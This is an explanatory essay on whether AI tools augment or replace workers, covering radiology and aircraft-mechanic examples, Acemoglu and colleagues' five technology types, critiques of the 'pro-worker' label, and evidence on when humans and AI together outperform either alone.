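# Designing AI to Augment Rather Than Replace Workers, and the Trade-off Between Performance and Interpretability

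## Tasks, tools and the idea of machines that work with people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change work in two broad ways. They can take over tasks that workers used to do, which economists call automation, or make workers better at tasks they still do, which economists call augmentation. Some economists and computer scientists think that companies put too much effort into automation. They argue on both economic and engineering grounds. A tool that works with a person seems to need certain properties that a tool working alone could do without, chiefly that the person can understand and correct it. If those properties make the tool less accurate, slower or more expensive, it is not obvious who would choose to accept these drawbacks.

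### One job, six tasks

Most writing on the subject uses the task model of production, in which a job is a bundle of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call tasks the building blocks of work in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, and grant that an analyst can define a task broadly or narrowly.

Radiology, the medical specialty of reading X-rays and other scans, makes a good worked example, since experts were already predicting its automation ten years ago. Curtis Langlotz and a team at Stanford University went through the published literature to find out how radiologists spend their hours, as Morton reports in *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?*. With a few categories merged, their figures split the job like this:

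| Task | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Performing and interpreting scans | 66.7% |
| Talking with technologists, nurses and other radiologists | 7.6% |
| Protocolling (deciding how staff should carry out a scan) | 5.5% |
| Talking with the clinicians who treat the patient | 3.3% |
| Answering questions about orders | 0.7% |
| Talking with patients | 0.2% |

Personal time and a miscellaneous category fill the rest. These shares are less certain than their decimals suggest. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of a 2025 article by Deena Mousa, gives 36 per cent for interpreting images and assigns most of the week to patients, teaching and administration. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of "interpreting". O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, divides the job more finely. Its entries, as reproduced by the careers site Roadtrip Nation,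 list taking a patient's history, reading the scan and writing the report as separate tasks. The choice of figure makes a large difference to forecasts. If a tool halves interpretation time, the week's work takes a third fewer hours when interpretation fills two thirds of the week, but only 18 per cent fewer when it fills 36 per cent.

Automation, in this model, means that a machine takes over a person's task. In radiology, software would pick out scans that are almost certainly normal, so that no radiologist looks at them. According to studies the Stanford team reviewed, this could cover up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40 per cent of outpatient X-rays. Augmentation means that a tool makes a person more capable at tasks they still do, or able to do new ones. For example, software drafts a report and the radiologist checks and signs it, which the team credit with a 15 per cent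 gain in productivity for X-rays. Radiology experts told CNN about other such uses, including deciding which scans to read first, improving image quality and helping to summarise reports.

A drafting tool saves radiologists' hours just as delegation does, so the distinction between them doesn't determine what happens to employment. The team counts both in its projection that AI could cut the need for radiologists' time by up to a third within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent. It still expects few job losses because the number of scans keeps growing. A 50 per cent rise in scans would offset a one-third cut in hours per scan, and the volume of cross-sectional scans such as CT and MRI nearly doubled in the past decade. American hospitals offered 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, four per cent more than the year before, and Slashdot puts radiologists' average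 pay at $520,000.

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) makes a related point about whole jobs. Reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks that O*NET lists for a radiologist, and when Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined 950 occupations, they found none in which machine learning could do every task. Machines can do many more tasks now than when that study was done, but their effect on a job still depends on which tasks remain and whether those tasks still need the same person.

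Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a narrower term than augmentation. They call AI "pro-worker" when it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the five types of technology they distinguish, only the type that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. They define a new task as work that requires human expertise and did not exist before the technology.

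### Two aims from the early years of computing

Researchers disagreed about what computers were for long before they had a task model to describe the disagreement. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) proposed that ten people spend two months on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Its targets included "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, continues this aim in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that Acemoglu and colleagues quote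 with some alarm.

Brynjolfsson traces the habit of copying human abilities back to Turing and considers it a trap because, as machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that this is unfair to Turing because he was offering a thought experiment about the power of digital computers. The incentive to automate was much older, and nineteenth-century knitting frames already imitated craftsmen's work cheaply. Gonçalves seems to be right about the history, but the worry about bargaining power does not depend on who started the habit.

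The other aim has two founding texts. The first is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). In 1957 he had tried to log what he did during working hours, and he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he needed to compare six experiments that had each used a different measure. Converting the data took hours of calculation, but the comparison then took only seconds. Licklider admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but he based a proposed division of labour on it. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and deal with rare cases, while computers did the routine work between decisions. He contrasted this with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, where operators had to do whatever could not feasibly be automated.

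Under the task model, Licklider's partnership involves a lot of automation, because the machine takes over plotting and calculating so that the scientist can do more of everything else. Licklider also mentions spending hours instructing an assistant how to plot. The machine would take over exactly that assistant's tasks, but the paper does not discuss what would happen to the assistant. Gonçalves raises the same problem with the knitting frame, whose operator looks "augmented" only if one ignores the several workers it displaced, and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and undertested. Anyone who calls a tool augmenting should at least say whose work it augments.

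Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines would probably surpass the brain in most of its functions one day, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be capable of militarily significant thinking by about 1980. That left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, although "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Such forecasts still matter to investment in tools for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close, but they acknowledge that a firm expecting it within a few years would see little point in making that investment.

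The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a more detailed plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). His goal was to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect at a screen three feet across, entering floor slabs and walls while a computer redrew the building. When the architect checks for glare, the computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision. Engelbart called the computer a "clerk", which raises the same question as Licklider's assistant.

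Engelbart also divided work into steps, much as economists do now. In his account, writing a memo consists of planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing the copy and distributing it, as well as organising these steps. He sorted steps into those that a person does alone, those that a tool does alone and those that need both. The bare task model lacks this last category. Changing one step could change the others. A machine that let writers rearrange old drafts quickly would alter how they planned and how much complexity they could handle, so Engelbart wanted to redesign the person's tools, language, methods and training together.

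Engelbart did not expect the market to do this quickly. He thought equipment would arrive slowly and people would change their habits gradually, but that an active research effort could guide and speed up the process. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* complains that research and market forces then took a very different course. The institute exists to promote Engelbart's ideas, however, and one could answer that word processors and spreadsheets did reach most offices.

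### Trained models, black boxes and agents

The computers Licklider and Engelbart used followed instructions that a programmer wrote. Most present AI instead relies on a trained model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which nobody sets by hand. For example, CheXNet, a 2017 model that looks for pneumonia, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays. For each image, the model produced a probability of disease, and a training program compared that output with the image's label and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the developers froze the values, and the model could classify X-rays from outside the training set. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn in a similar way by predicting the next fragment of a text, and the biggest have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

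Engineers call a large trained model a black box, which is a little misleading. Anyone who has the file can read every number in it, but they lack an explanation of what the numbers do in terms a person could follow. Engelbart's report described how experts could explain an impressive computer program level by level. A programmer would explain the statements, then the functions beneath them, then the machine's basic commands, and hardware designers would continue down to the transistors. At each level, somebody had arranged the parts for a reason and could state it. A language model still runs on hardware and code of that kind, but most of its behaviour comes from parameters that no one chose. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Researchers pursue it either by building models that people can read or by explaining opaque ones after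 training.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human input. Typically, a user gives a language model a goal, the model proposes an action such as searching a database or running some code, other software executes it, and the model uses the result to propose the next action. This loop continues until the model indicates that the task is complete. In 1960, Licklider distinguished between the "courses" people give computers, meaning exact steps in order, and the "goals" they give one another, with some criterion for knowing when they have finished. For example, few people who leave Boston for Los Angeles write out the whole route beforehand. Agents are harder to supervise because they are given goals, so the user has to discover the steps during the work or afterwards. Controllability, the degree to which a person can direct, correct or stop a system while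 it works, matters more for an agent than for a model that only labels X-rays.

### What "performance" can mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with agreed answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and with people. In Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa writes that CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. It also classifies a scan in under a second, costs nothing and runs on a single consumer graphics chip. Accuracy, speed and cost are three kinds of performance. Developers of language models often use a fourth, training loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are on its training examples.

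None of them is the same as doing well in a job. Radiology models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital, according to the Slashdot summary. It also says that only 48 per cent of radiologists use AI, although US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. Averages also hide differences in the kinds of mistakes made. Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that a system more reliable than a skilled radiologist on certain images will still make some mistakes that people would not.

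If a hospital requires a radiologist to sign every report that an AI system drafts, each report takes longer and costs more. Accuracy may rise if the radiologist catches errors, or fall if the radiologist overrules correct findings. Training loss does not change. The claim that human control reduces performance could therefore be right about speed and expense but wrong about accuracy and training loss, so it means little until its author names the measure.

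### The argument in five premises

Writers who want AI designed for workers do not usually set out their whole case in one place. Put together from its parts, a common version has five premises:

1. Augmenting designs are possible. Developers can build AI systems that make people more capable at their tasks or able to do new ones.
2. Such designs need systems that people can understand and direct.
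3. Those properties cost performance, on some measure that buyers care about.
4. Markets therefore supply too little of them.
5. Public policy should correct the shortfall.

One premise can fail while others hold. For premise 1, *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) gives working examples, including coding assistants and a program that lets new teachers practise on simulated students. These show that augmentation is possible, but not how often it beats automation. Premise 2 could still fail for many tools. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a good AI collaborator to a contractor's laser level, which is useful without being infallible. It is also useful to people who don't know how a laser works, presumably because they can check the result against the house frame. Premise 2 looks stronger where errors are hard to spot.

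Premise 4 needs the closest examination. Its "therefore" suggests that markets fall short because of the loss of performance in premise 3, but the economists give mostly different reasons. Acemoglu and colleagues point to managers who automate to weaken a union or to keep a larger share of profits from their workers, and to developers whose business models and ideals favour automation. Brynjolfsson adds externalities, the effects of a choice on people other than the one who makes it. When a worker loses a livelihood, the damage spreads to a family and a town that had no say in the decision to automate. All of these reasons could hold even if interpretability didn't reduce performance. The market could also supply enough interpretability despite a large loss of performance, since a hospital, for example, has its own reasons to pay for a system whose mistakes its staff can catch.

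Evidence that companies favour automation does not settle premise 4 either. Constantinides and Quercia classified 24,758 AI-related patents and report that automation dominates. That is equally consistent with a market failure and with augmentation being harder to build, which is one of their own explanations.

Premise 4 is not enough to establish premise 5, because a government can make a shortfall worse by backing the wrong designs. Premise 5 can also be true without premise 4, if voters want a different distribution of income from the one an efficient market would produce. Acemoglu and colleagues base their nine policy proposals on premises 1, 4 and 5 alone. Their case would still hold if readable models were just as accurate as opaque ones, but it would fail without premise 1, because there would be no augmenting designs for a market to undersupply or a government to support.

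## What counts as augmenting a worker

A tool can make workers more capable and still leave them earning less. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore define pro-worker technology partly by its effect on the value of human expertise. In their account, expertise is well paid when a worthwhile activity requires it and few people have it. American crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but crossing guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, whereas a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A new technology can change the value of expertise by changing how much work requires it or how many people can supply it.

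### Five types of technology

The three economists sort technologies into five types. They rate each type by its effect on output per hour, the value of human expertise, and labour's share of income, meaning the part that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as machines and software. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Type | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour's share |
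|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Rises | Could rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | Pulse oximeter | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |
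| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Rises | Rises | Rises |

"Labour-augmenting" is narrower here than augmentation in general, and means only that workers get better or faster at what they already do. An electrician with an electric cable stripper finishes more installations in a day, but the price of an installation may drop, and if it drops by more than output rises, the electrician earns less. Replacing the stripper with a better model counts as capital-augmenting because it improves the machine, though the consequences for the electrician are much the same. Neither change moves tasks between people and machines, so labour's share barely moves. The economists limit this claim in an endnote, because machines that became more productive at every task would take over tasks from people, much as automation does. A language model that gets better at many kinds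 of work at once seems closer to that broad case than to a better cable stripper.

Automation moves tasks from workers to machines. Once a robot lays cable by itself, knowing how to lay cable is worth little, whatever job the installers do next. How much workers lose depends on which task is automated. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated part of their work, but they have resisted AI, including with a long strike in 2023, because it threatens the storytelling that studios pay them for.

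An expertise-leveling technology lets people do tasks that used to need someone with different or longer training. A medical technician with a pulse oximeter can quickly read a patient's blood oxygen. Before the device, a phlebotomist drew blood, a laboratory technician analysed it and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. The medical technician gains, while the others lose some of their scarcity value unless they can move to harder work.

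New task-creating technologies are the only type with a positive rating in every column. Ethernet networks, fibre optics and lighting that responds to whether a room is occupied gave electricians new systems to plan, install and maintain. Such technologies raise demand for expertise that hardly existed before, so there are no established experts for newcomers to undercut, and people rather than machines do the added work. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call only this type unambiguously pro-worker, meaning that it creates only winners.

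The economists' own historical account qualifies this strong claim. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, so new work matters a great deal in total. After 1980, however, much of it appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree, and it mostly did not help the workers without degrees whom automation had displaced. New work can also pay badly. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. Warehouse picking was arguably a new occupation, but almost anyone could learn it, and the economists classify such jobs as "more work" rather than "new work".

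### Three imagined tools for aircraft mechanics

To show how the types differ, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI products for one occupation, aircraft maintenance and repair. About 161,000 people did this work in the United States in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need specific training, and those who want certification must pass federal exams.

The first product, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat to guide an uncertified person through each inspection and repair. Its developers hope to eventually replace that person with a robot. Mechanics' pay would fall because airlines would no longer need to pay for training the job did not use. This would happen even if the robots never worked and cheaper maintenance led airlines to hire more people.

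The AMT Assistant, named for the mechanics' job title, uses diagnostic data, photographs and notes that a trained mechanic uploads from the aircraft bay. It asks further questions, recommends tests and procedures, advises on regulations and fills in the paperwork. It also generates realistic practice cases, as a flight simulator does for pilots. It lets mechanics diagnose rare faults that they could not have diagnosed before, which counts as a new task. Junior mechanics can also take on work that used to go to senior ones, which counts as leveling, so the senior mechanics may face more competition.

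AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft. They practise on simulated vehicles, then get live support in the field. Acemoglu and colleagues call it unequivocally pro-worker because, "by assumption", there are almost no spacecraft technicians for the trainees to compete with.

Liftoff's classification depends on that assumption. Rocket companies create the demand for spacecraft maintenance, and Liftoff helps to supply the people. If thousands of experienced spacecraft technicians already existed, the same software would be an expertise-leveling tool. The economists anticipate this and imagine a "Liftoff II" that today's trainees will resent once they are the incumbents. This worries them less because, they argue, most people dislike competition in practice. That may be reasonable, but a product can still move from one category to another without any change to its code.

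Acemoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that the Automator would open a trade to people who might otherwise have had worse jobs. Ride-hailing apps opened taxi driving to more people by removing the need to know the streets. The pay of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 per cent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018, but the newcomers came to outnumber the drivers they competed with. Acemoglu and colleagues still decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker.

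### Patent examiners, delivery riders and cleaners

Real tools are harder to classify. In 2021 the US patent office began adding AI to the software its examiners use to find prior art, the earlier inventions and publications they check to judge whether an application is new. With a tool called More Like This, an examiner marks a relevant document and gets similar ones, including some that describe the same idea in different words. The examiner can also give more weight to the unusual parts of an invention and less to common industry terms. Examiners used to rely on manual review and searches by exact criteria, and could spend a full day going through thousands of documents for one application. Queries that took hours now take seconds, and by June 2024 almost 80 per cent of examiners had used at least one AI search feature.

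Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the patent tool pro-worker. Examiners' judgement becomes more valuable if they use the saved time for deeper comparisons that were not feasible before, but the tool may simply save labour if they only do the same work faster. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) reports that, at the paper's launch, Autor suggested asking whether a technology makes expertise "more useful, rather than less necessary". The patent tool could easily do both, since each examiner might do better work while the office needs fewer of them.

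The case with the best evidence comes from food delivery in China. Riders there often have to phone a customer to get through a gate or find the right building, which is difficult for riders who are deaf or hard of hearing. One of the country's two main platforms gave these riders a tool that phones the customer and speaks a message in a natural-sounding voice. The rider picks a standard message or types one, such as a request for the door code. *Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare how deaf and hearing riders' results changed once the tool arrived.

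Chen and Hoffman gave the figures in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). Before the tool, deaf and hard-of-hearing riders earned 10 per cent less per hour, although the platform paid everyone the same rate per delivery. They were slower on the final leg and received bad ratings, which carry a fine, over 30 per cent more often. The tool closed these gaps to different degrees:

| Gap between deaf and hearing riders | Share closed |
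|---|---|
| Substantially late deliveries | All |
| Speed of the final leg | About three quarters |
| Bad ratings | About two thirds |
| Hourly pay | About one third |

The effects were strongest for riders with profound hearing loss, who made up about half of the deaf and hard-of-hearing group. The effects did not vary noticeably with a rider's previous productivity or experience. Deaf and hard-of-hearing riders already worked longer hours and quit less often than hearing riders, and both differences grew. They also became more profitable for the platform, and its rival soon introduced a similar tool.

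The accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on some details. Chen and Hoffman date the tool to mid-2022, while Acemoglu and colleagues date it to 2024 and say the ratings gap closed fully. AEI's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities* reports that the pay gap shrank from 8 to 3 per cent, figures that probably come from an earlier draft.

Acemoglu and colleagues count the tool as pro-worker because a rider's main skill is getting food across a city, and the tool lets deaf riders be paid properly for that skill. But by their own table it looks like leveling, because it let another group of workers do an existing task, phoning customers. Leveling can hurt incumbents, here the hearing riders, and the study's method is poorly suited to detecting that. If deaf riders won orders from hearing ones, the comparison would count the hearing riders'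 loss as part of the deaf riders' relative gain. Any such loss is probably tiny for each person, since the platform has millions of riders. Most people would still call the tool good for workers, which suggests that "creates only winners" is too strict a standard for ordinary use.

Software for cleaners is difficult to classify because similar technology can serve opposite ends. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that a start-up developed with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest. It reads the work orders, prompts each cleaner through the tasks and repeats the prompts when needed. For a stubborn grease stain, it might recommend a product and a technique and show a video. It then uses computer vision to check the result against the contract and sends the cleaner back if something is missing. Amazon Flex is the phone app through which Amazon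 hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technically, but consider only the Companion potentially pro-worker, because its designers meant it to build workers' autonomy and confidence.

Employers may use a tool for purposes its designers did not intend. For example, a camera meant to show cleaners that a floor is clean can also show their supervisor. The economists admit they cannot tell whether employers will find the Companion more profitable when they use it the way Amazon uses Flex. The Companion also resembles their Automator, since both use a camera to direct a worker step by step. Perhaps the main difference is that mechanics have a scarce, well-paid skill to lose and cleaners mostly do not.

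There is less evidence for the other examples. Engineers at Schneider Electric reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time with an AI assistant, but Acemoglu and colleagues have no data to assess the assistant's effect on wages. Another example, a tool to help teachers group pupils and plan lessons, does not exist yet, and they are among its developers.

### Can expertise be widespread and scarce?

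The economist Joshua Gans objected early in 2026 that the definition contains a paradox. A pro-worker technology has to expand what workers can do, which spreads expertise, and also make expertise more valuable, which normally means keeping it scarce. Gans thinks an ordinary person would count labour-augmenting tools, expertise-leveling tools and new tasks as pro-worker, and would be surprised to find that only new tasks qualify.

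Education is Gans's main counterexample. When few people could read and write, those skills paid very well. Schools then taught everyone else, and literacy stopped earning a premium. This was leveling on a huge scale, yet nobody argues that universal schooling was bad for workers. Gans applies the same reasoning to the planned teaching tool. It might make skilled teachers more valuable. Or it might allow many more people to teach well, which would be leveling but could be excellent for places short of teachers.

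The paradox is weaker than it first appears, because the value of expertise depends on supply relative to demand. If demand grows faster than supply, a skill can become both more common and better paid. Acemoglu and colleagues' own paper gives the example of data scientists, a job title that dates from around 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. The economists also rate the overall effect of leveling as ambiguous, so their scheme would class universal schooling as ambiguous rather than anti-worker. They list lower prices and new opportunities for novices among leveling's benefits, and they favour looser licensing rules so that nurse practitioners, for example, can do more of what doctors do.

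That is still an odd verdict on schooling, and I think Gans is right about the label, if not about the logic. The top rating goes to technologies that leave existing experts as scarce as before. A technology that raised the pay of a million low earners but trimmed that of ten thousand specialists would not get that rating. Someone who cares mainly about low earners, or about workers' total income, would want a different test.

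### Whether the effect belongs to the tool or the economy

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a more basic objection. Tadepalli accepts that expanding what workers can do is a feature of a technology, but argues that making their skills more valuable is not, because that depends on how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper and on what happens in the rest of the economy.

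Fertiliser raises harvests without taking over any farm worker's task, but people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work, yet for a while the total number of tellers held steady or rose slightly, according to James Bessen's data, summarised in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, reports that a cash machine handled a transaction for 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller, and that the average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the remaining tellers spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

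Regulators had also loosened the rules on opening branches, so cash machines were not the only cause of the growth in branches. The usual figures also do not show a rise in the number of tellers. Urban branches grew by a little over 40 per cent between 1988 and 2004, but with 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks would have needed about 60 per cent more branches to keep the same number of tellers.

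Then customers began to bank by phone. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, finds that branch closures spiked as mobile and online banking reduced visits. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. Tadepalli concludes that a machine built to replace tellers helped their employment, and that the phone, which nobody designed with tellers in mind, destroyed much of it.

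A small calculation isolates the mechanism. Suppose a tool halves the labour needed for each unit of a product, and the price halves too. The elasticity of demand, written ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price: with an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 0.5 per cent. If ε stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Employment is labour per unit times units sold, so:

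employment after ÷ employment before = ½ × 2^ε = 2^(ε − 1)

Employment falls by about 29 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and rises by about 41 per cent at 1.5. The formula gives the same result whether the tool made workers twice as fast or took over half of their steps, which is Tadepalli's point.

The example favours workers by assuming that the price halves, which happens only if labour is the whole cost and competition passes on all of the saving. If wages make up half of the cost, the price falls by only a quarter. Employment then drops by about 23 per cent even with an elasticity of 1.5, and demand would need an elasticity of about 2.4 to keep everyone in work. The formula also stops being useful once a machine does the entire job, because extra demand then creates no work for people.

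Acemoglu and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. Fertiliser fits their labour- or capital-augmenting types, which they rate as ambiguous because prices can fall faster than output rises. Tadepalli grants that their framework allows for this ambiguity, even if their rhetoric does not. The phone is a less clear counterexample. Tadepalli says it meets Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of a pro-worker technology, but an app that accepts a photographed cheque does a task that tellers used to do, which is automation by any definition.

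A better reply is that the formula counts jobs, whereas their definition concerns the value of expertise. Suppose that the Automator and the AMT Assistant each halved the hours in a repair and cut its price equally. Demand for repairs and the number of hours airlines needed would then grow by the same amount with either tool. But only the Automator would let an airline fill those hours with untrained people at lower pay. The tool's design therefore makes a difference even when the economy is the same, though the size of that difference still depends on things outside the software, such as whether regulators keep requiring certified mechanics.

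This is compatible with the economists' own description of pro-worker AI as a vision for using technology, not a fundamentally distinct kind of technology. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* (2026), Johnson describes it as deploying AI so that demand for human expertise rises. On that reading, "pro-worker" describes how a tool is used in a particular occupation, compared with some other design or use. That is harder to certify in advance than a property of the software, which is a problem for any policy that has to pick tools to support. Judging whether More Like This is pro-worker would require finding out what the patent office did with the hours its examiners saved, which can't be learned from the share of examiners who have tried the tool.

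## When a person with an AI system does better than either alone

An employer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to keep a person on a task that an AI system does more accurately alone. That changes if the person and the system together are more accurate still. Complementarity means exactly this: the two together do better than the better of them alone. With h for the person's score, a for the system's and t for their joint score, the condition is:

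t > max(h, a)

Many studies test only whether a person does better with AI than without it. Suppose a person scores 60 alone and 75 with the help of a system that scores 90 by itself. The system has helped, but the employer could gain another 15 points by taking the person off the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that the comparison with the person alone still matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

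Even the stricter condition can mislead when researchers apply it to averages, a problem that *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) formalizes. For example, a system might score 80, and two workers might score 90 and 60 on their own. If the strong worker ignores the system and the weak one copies it, they average 85, which beats both their unaided average of 75 and the system's 80. Yet neither worker scored higher than they could have by either working alone or copying the system. The average rose only because each worker chose the better of those two options.

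### Different errors and different information

A person can add something to a more accurate system in two ways. The person and the system may make different errors on the same evidence, so that one is right where the other is wrong. Or the person may know something that the system doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiology. An opaque patch on a chest X-ray is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Software that receives only the image can't take the cough into account.

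How much a pair could gain depends on how often both are wrong on the same case. Suppose a system is right in 85 per cent of cases and a person in 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 3 per cent of cases (15 per cent of 20 per cent). If they tend to find the same cases hard, both might be wrong in 12 per cent.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
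| Both right | 68% | 77% |
| Only the system right | 17% | 8% |
| Only the person right | 12% | 3% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 12% |
| Best possible joint accuracy | 97% | 88% |

The last row assumes ideal selection, meaning that someone always picks the right answer when the person or the AI system has it. The person could add 12 points if the errors are independent, but only 3 if they overlap (third row).

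Real people also reject good advice. If a task has two possible answers, rejecting a right answer always means giving a wrong one. A person who rejects a tenth of the system's right advice therefore loses 8.5 points of accuracy, a tenth of the system's 85. If errors are independent, that person must correct 8.5 of the 12 points of correctable error, or 71 per cent, just to match the system's accuracy. If errors overlap, even a person who corrected all 3 correctable points would be less accurate than the system after rejecting more than about 3.5 per cent of its right advice.

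Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a person and an algorithm can do better together than either alone even if both do worse on the same kind of case. They find that this is easiest to achieve when their performance on those cases drops by very different amounts.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a general formula for how rejecting an AI system's answers affects accuracy. The formula assumes that the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. Joint accuracy then equals the system's accuracy, plus the share of cases where the person rightly overrides it, minus the share where the person wrongly overrides it. If the system is more accurate than the person, the pair does better than either alone exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

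They checked this against seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
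| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians working with the AI did better than either alone in three of the seven studies, the same three in which the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. The biggest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study with only seven orthopaedists and twelve images. Five of the seven studies simulated the AI, so the researchers chose its errors, and a real system might err on different cases.

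In the four failures, the clinicians kept their original answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements with the AI, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest a different explanation.

### What experiments had found by 2023

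Vaccaro and colleagues wrote the best-known review of this evidence. They registered their plan in advance, screened 5,126 papers, and kept only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. That left 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

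On average, people with AI did clearly better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average conceals two large splits:

| Group of results | Joint performance against the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with an open-ended answer | +0.19 |
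| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 |

The figure for creation tasks rests on only 34 results and is not statistically different from zero, although the gap between creation and decision tasks is significant. The evidence for the split by relative strength is much stronger. One group of researchers repeated an experiment on different material, keeping the interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy of 73 per cent the same. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with AI, which was better than either alone.

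Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This fits both the bird results and the clinical data above. In over 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, so a pair could do well only if that person could tell good advice from bad. A second reason is that a weaker AI makes more errors for a person to correct and gives less correct advice for them to reject by mistake.

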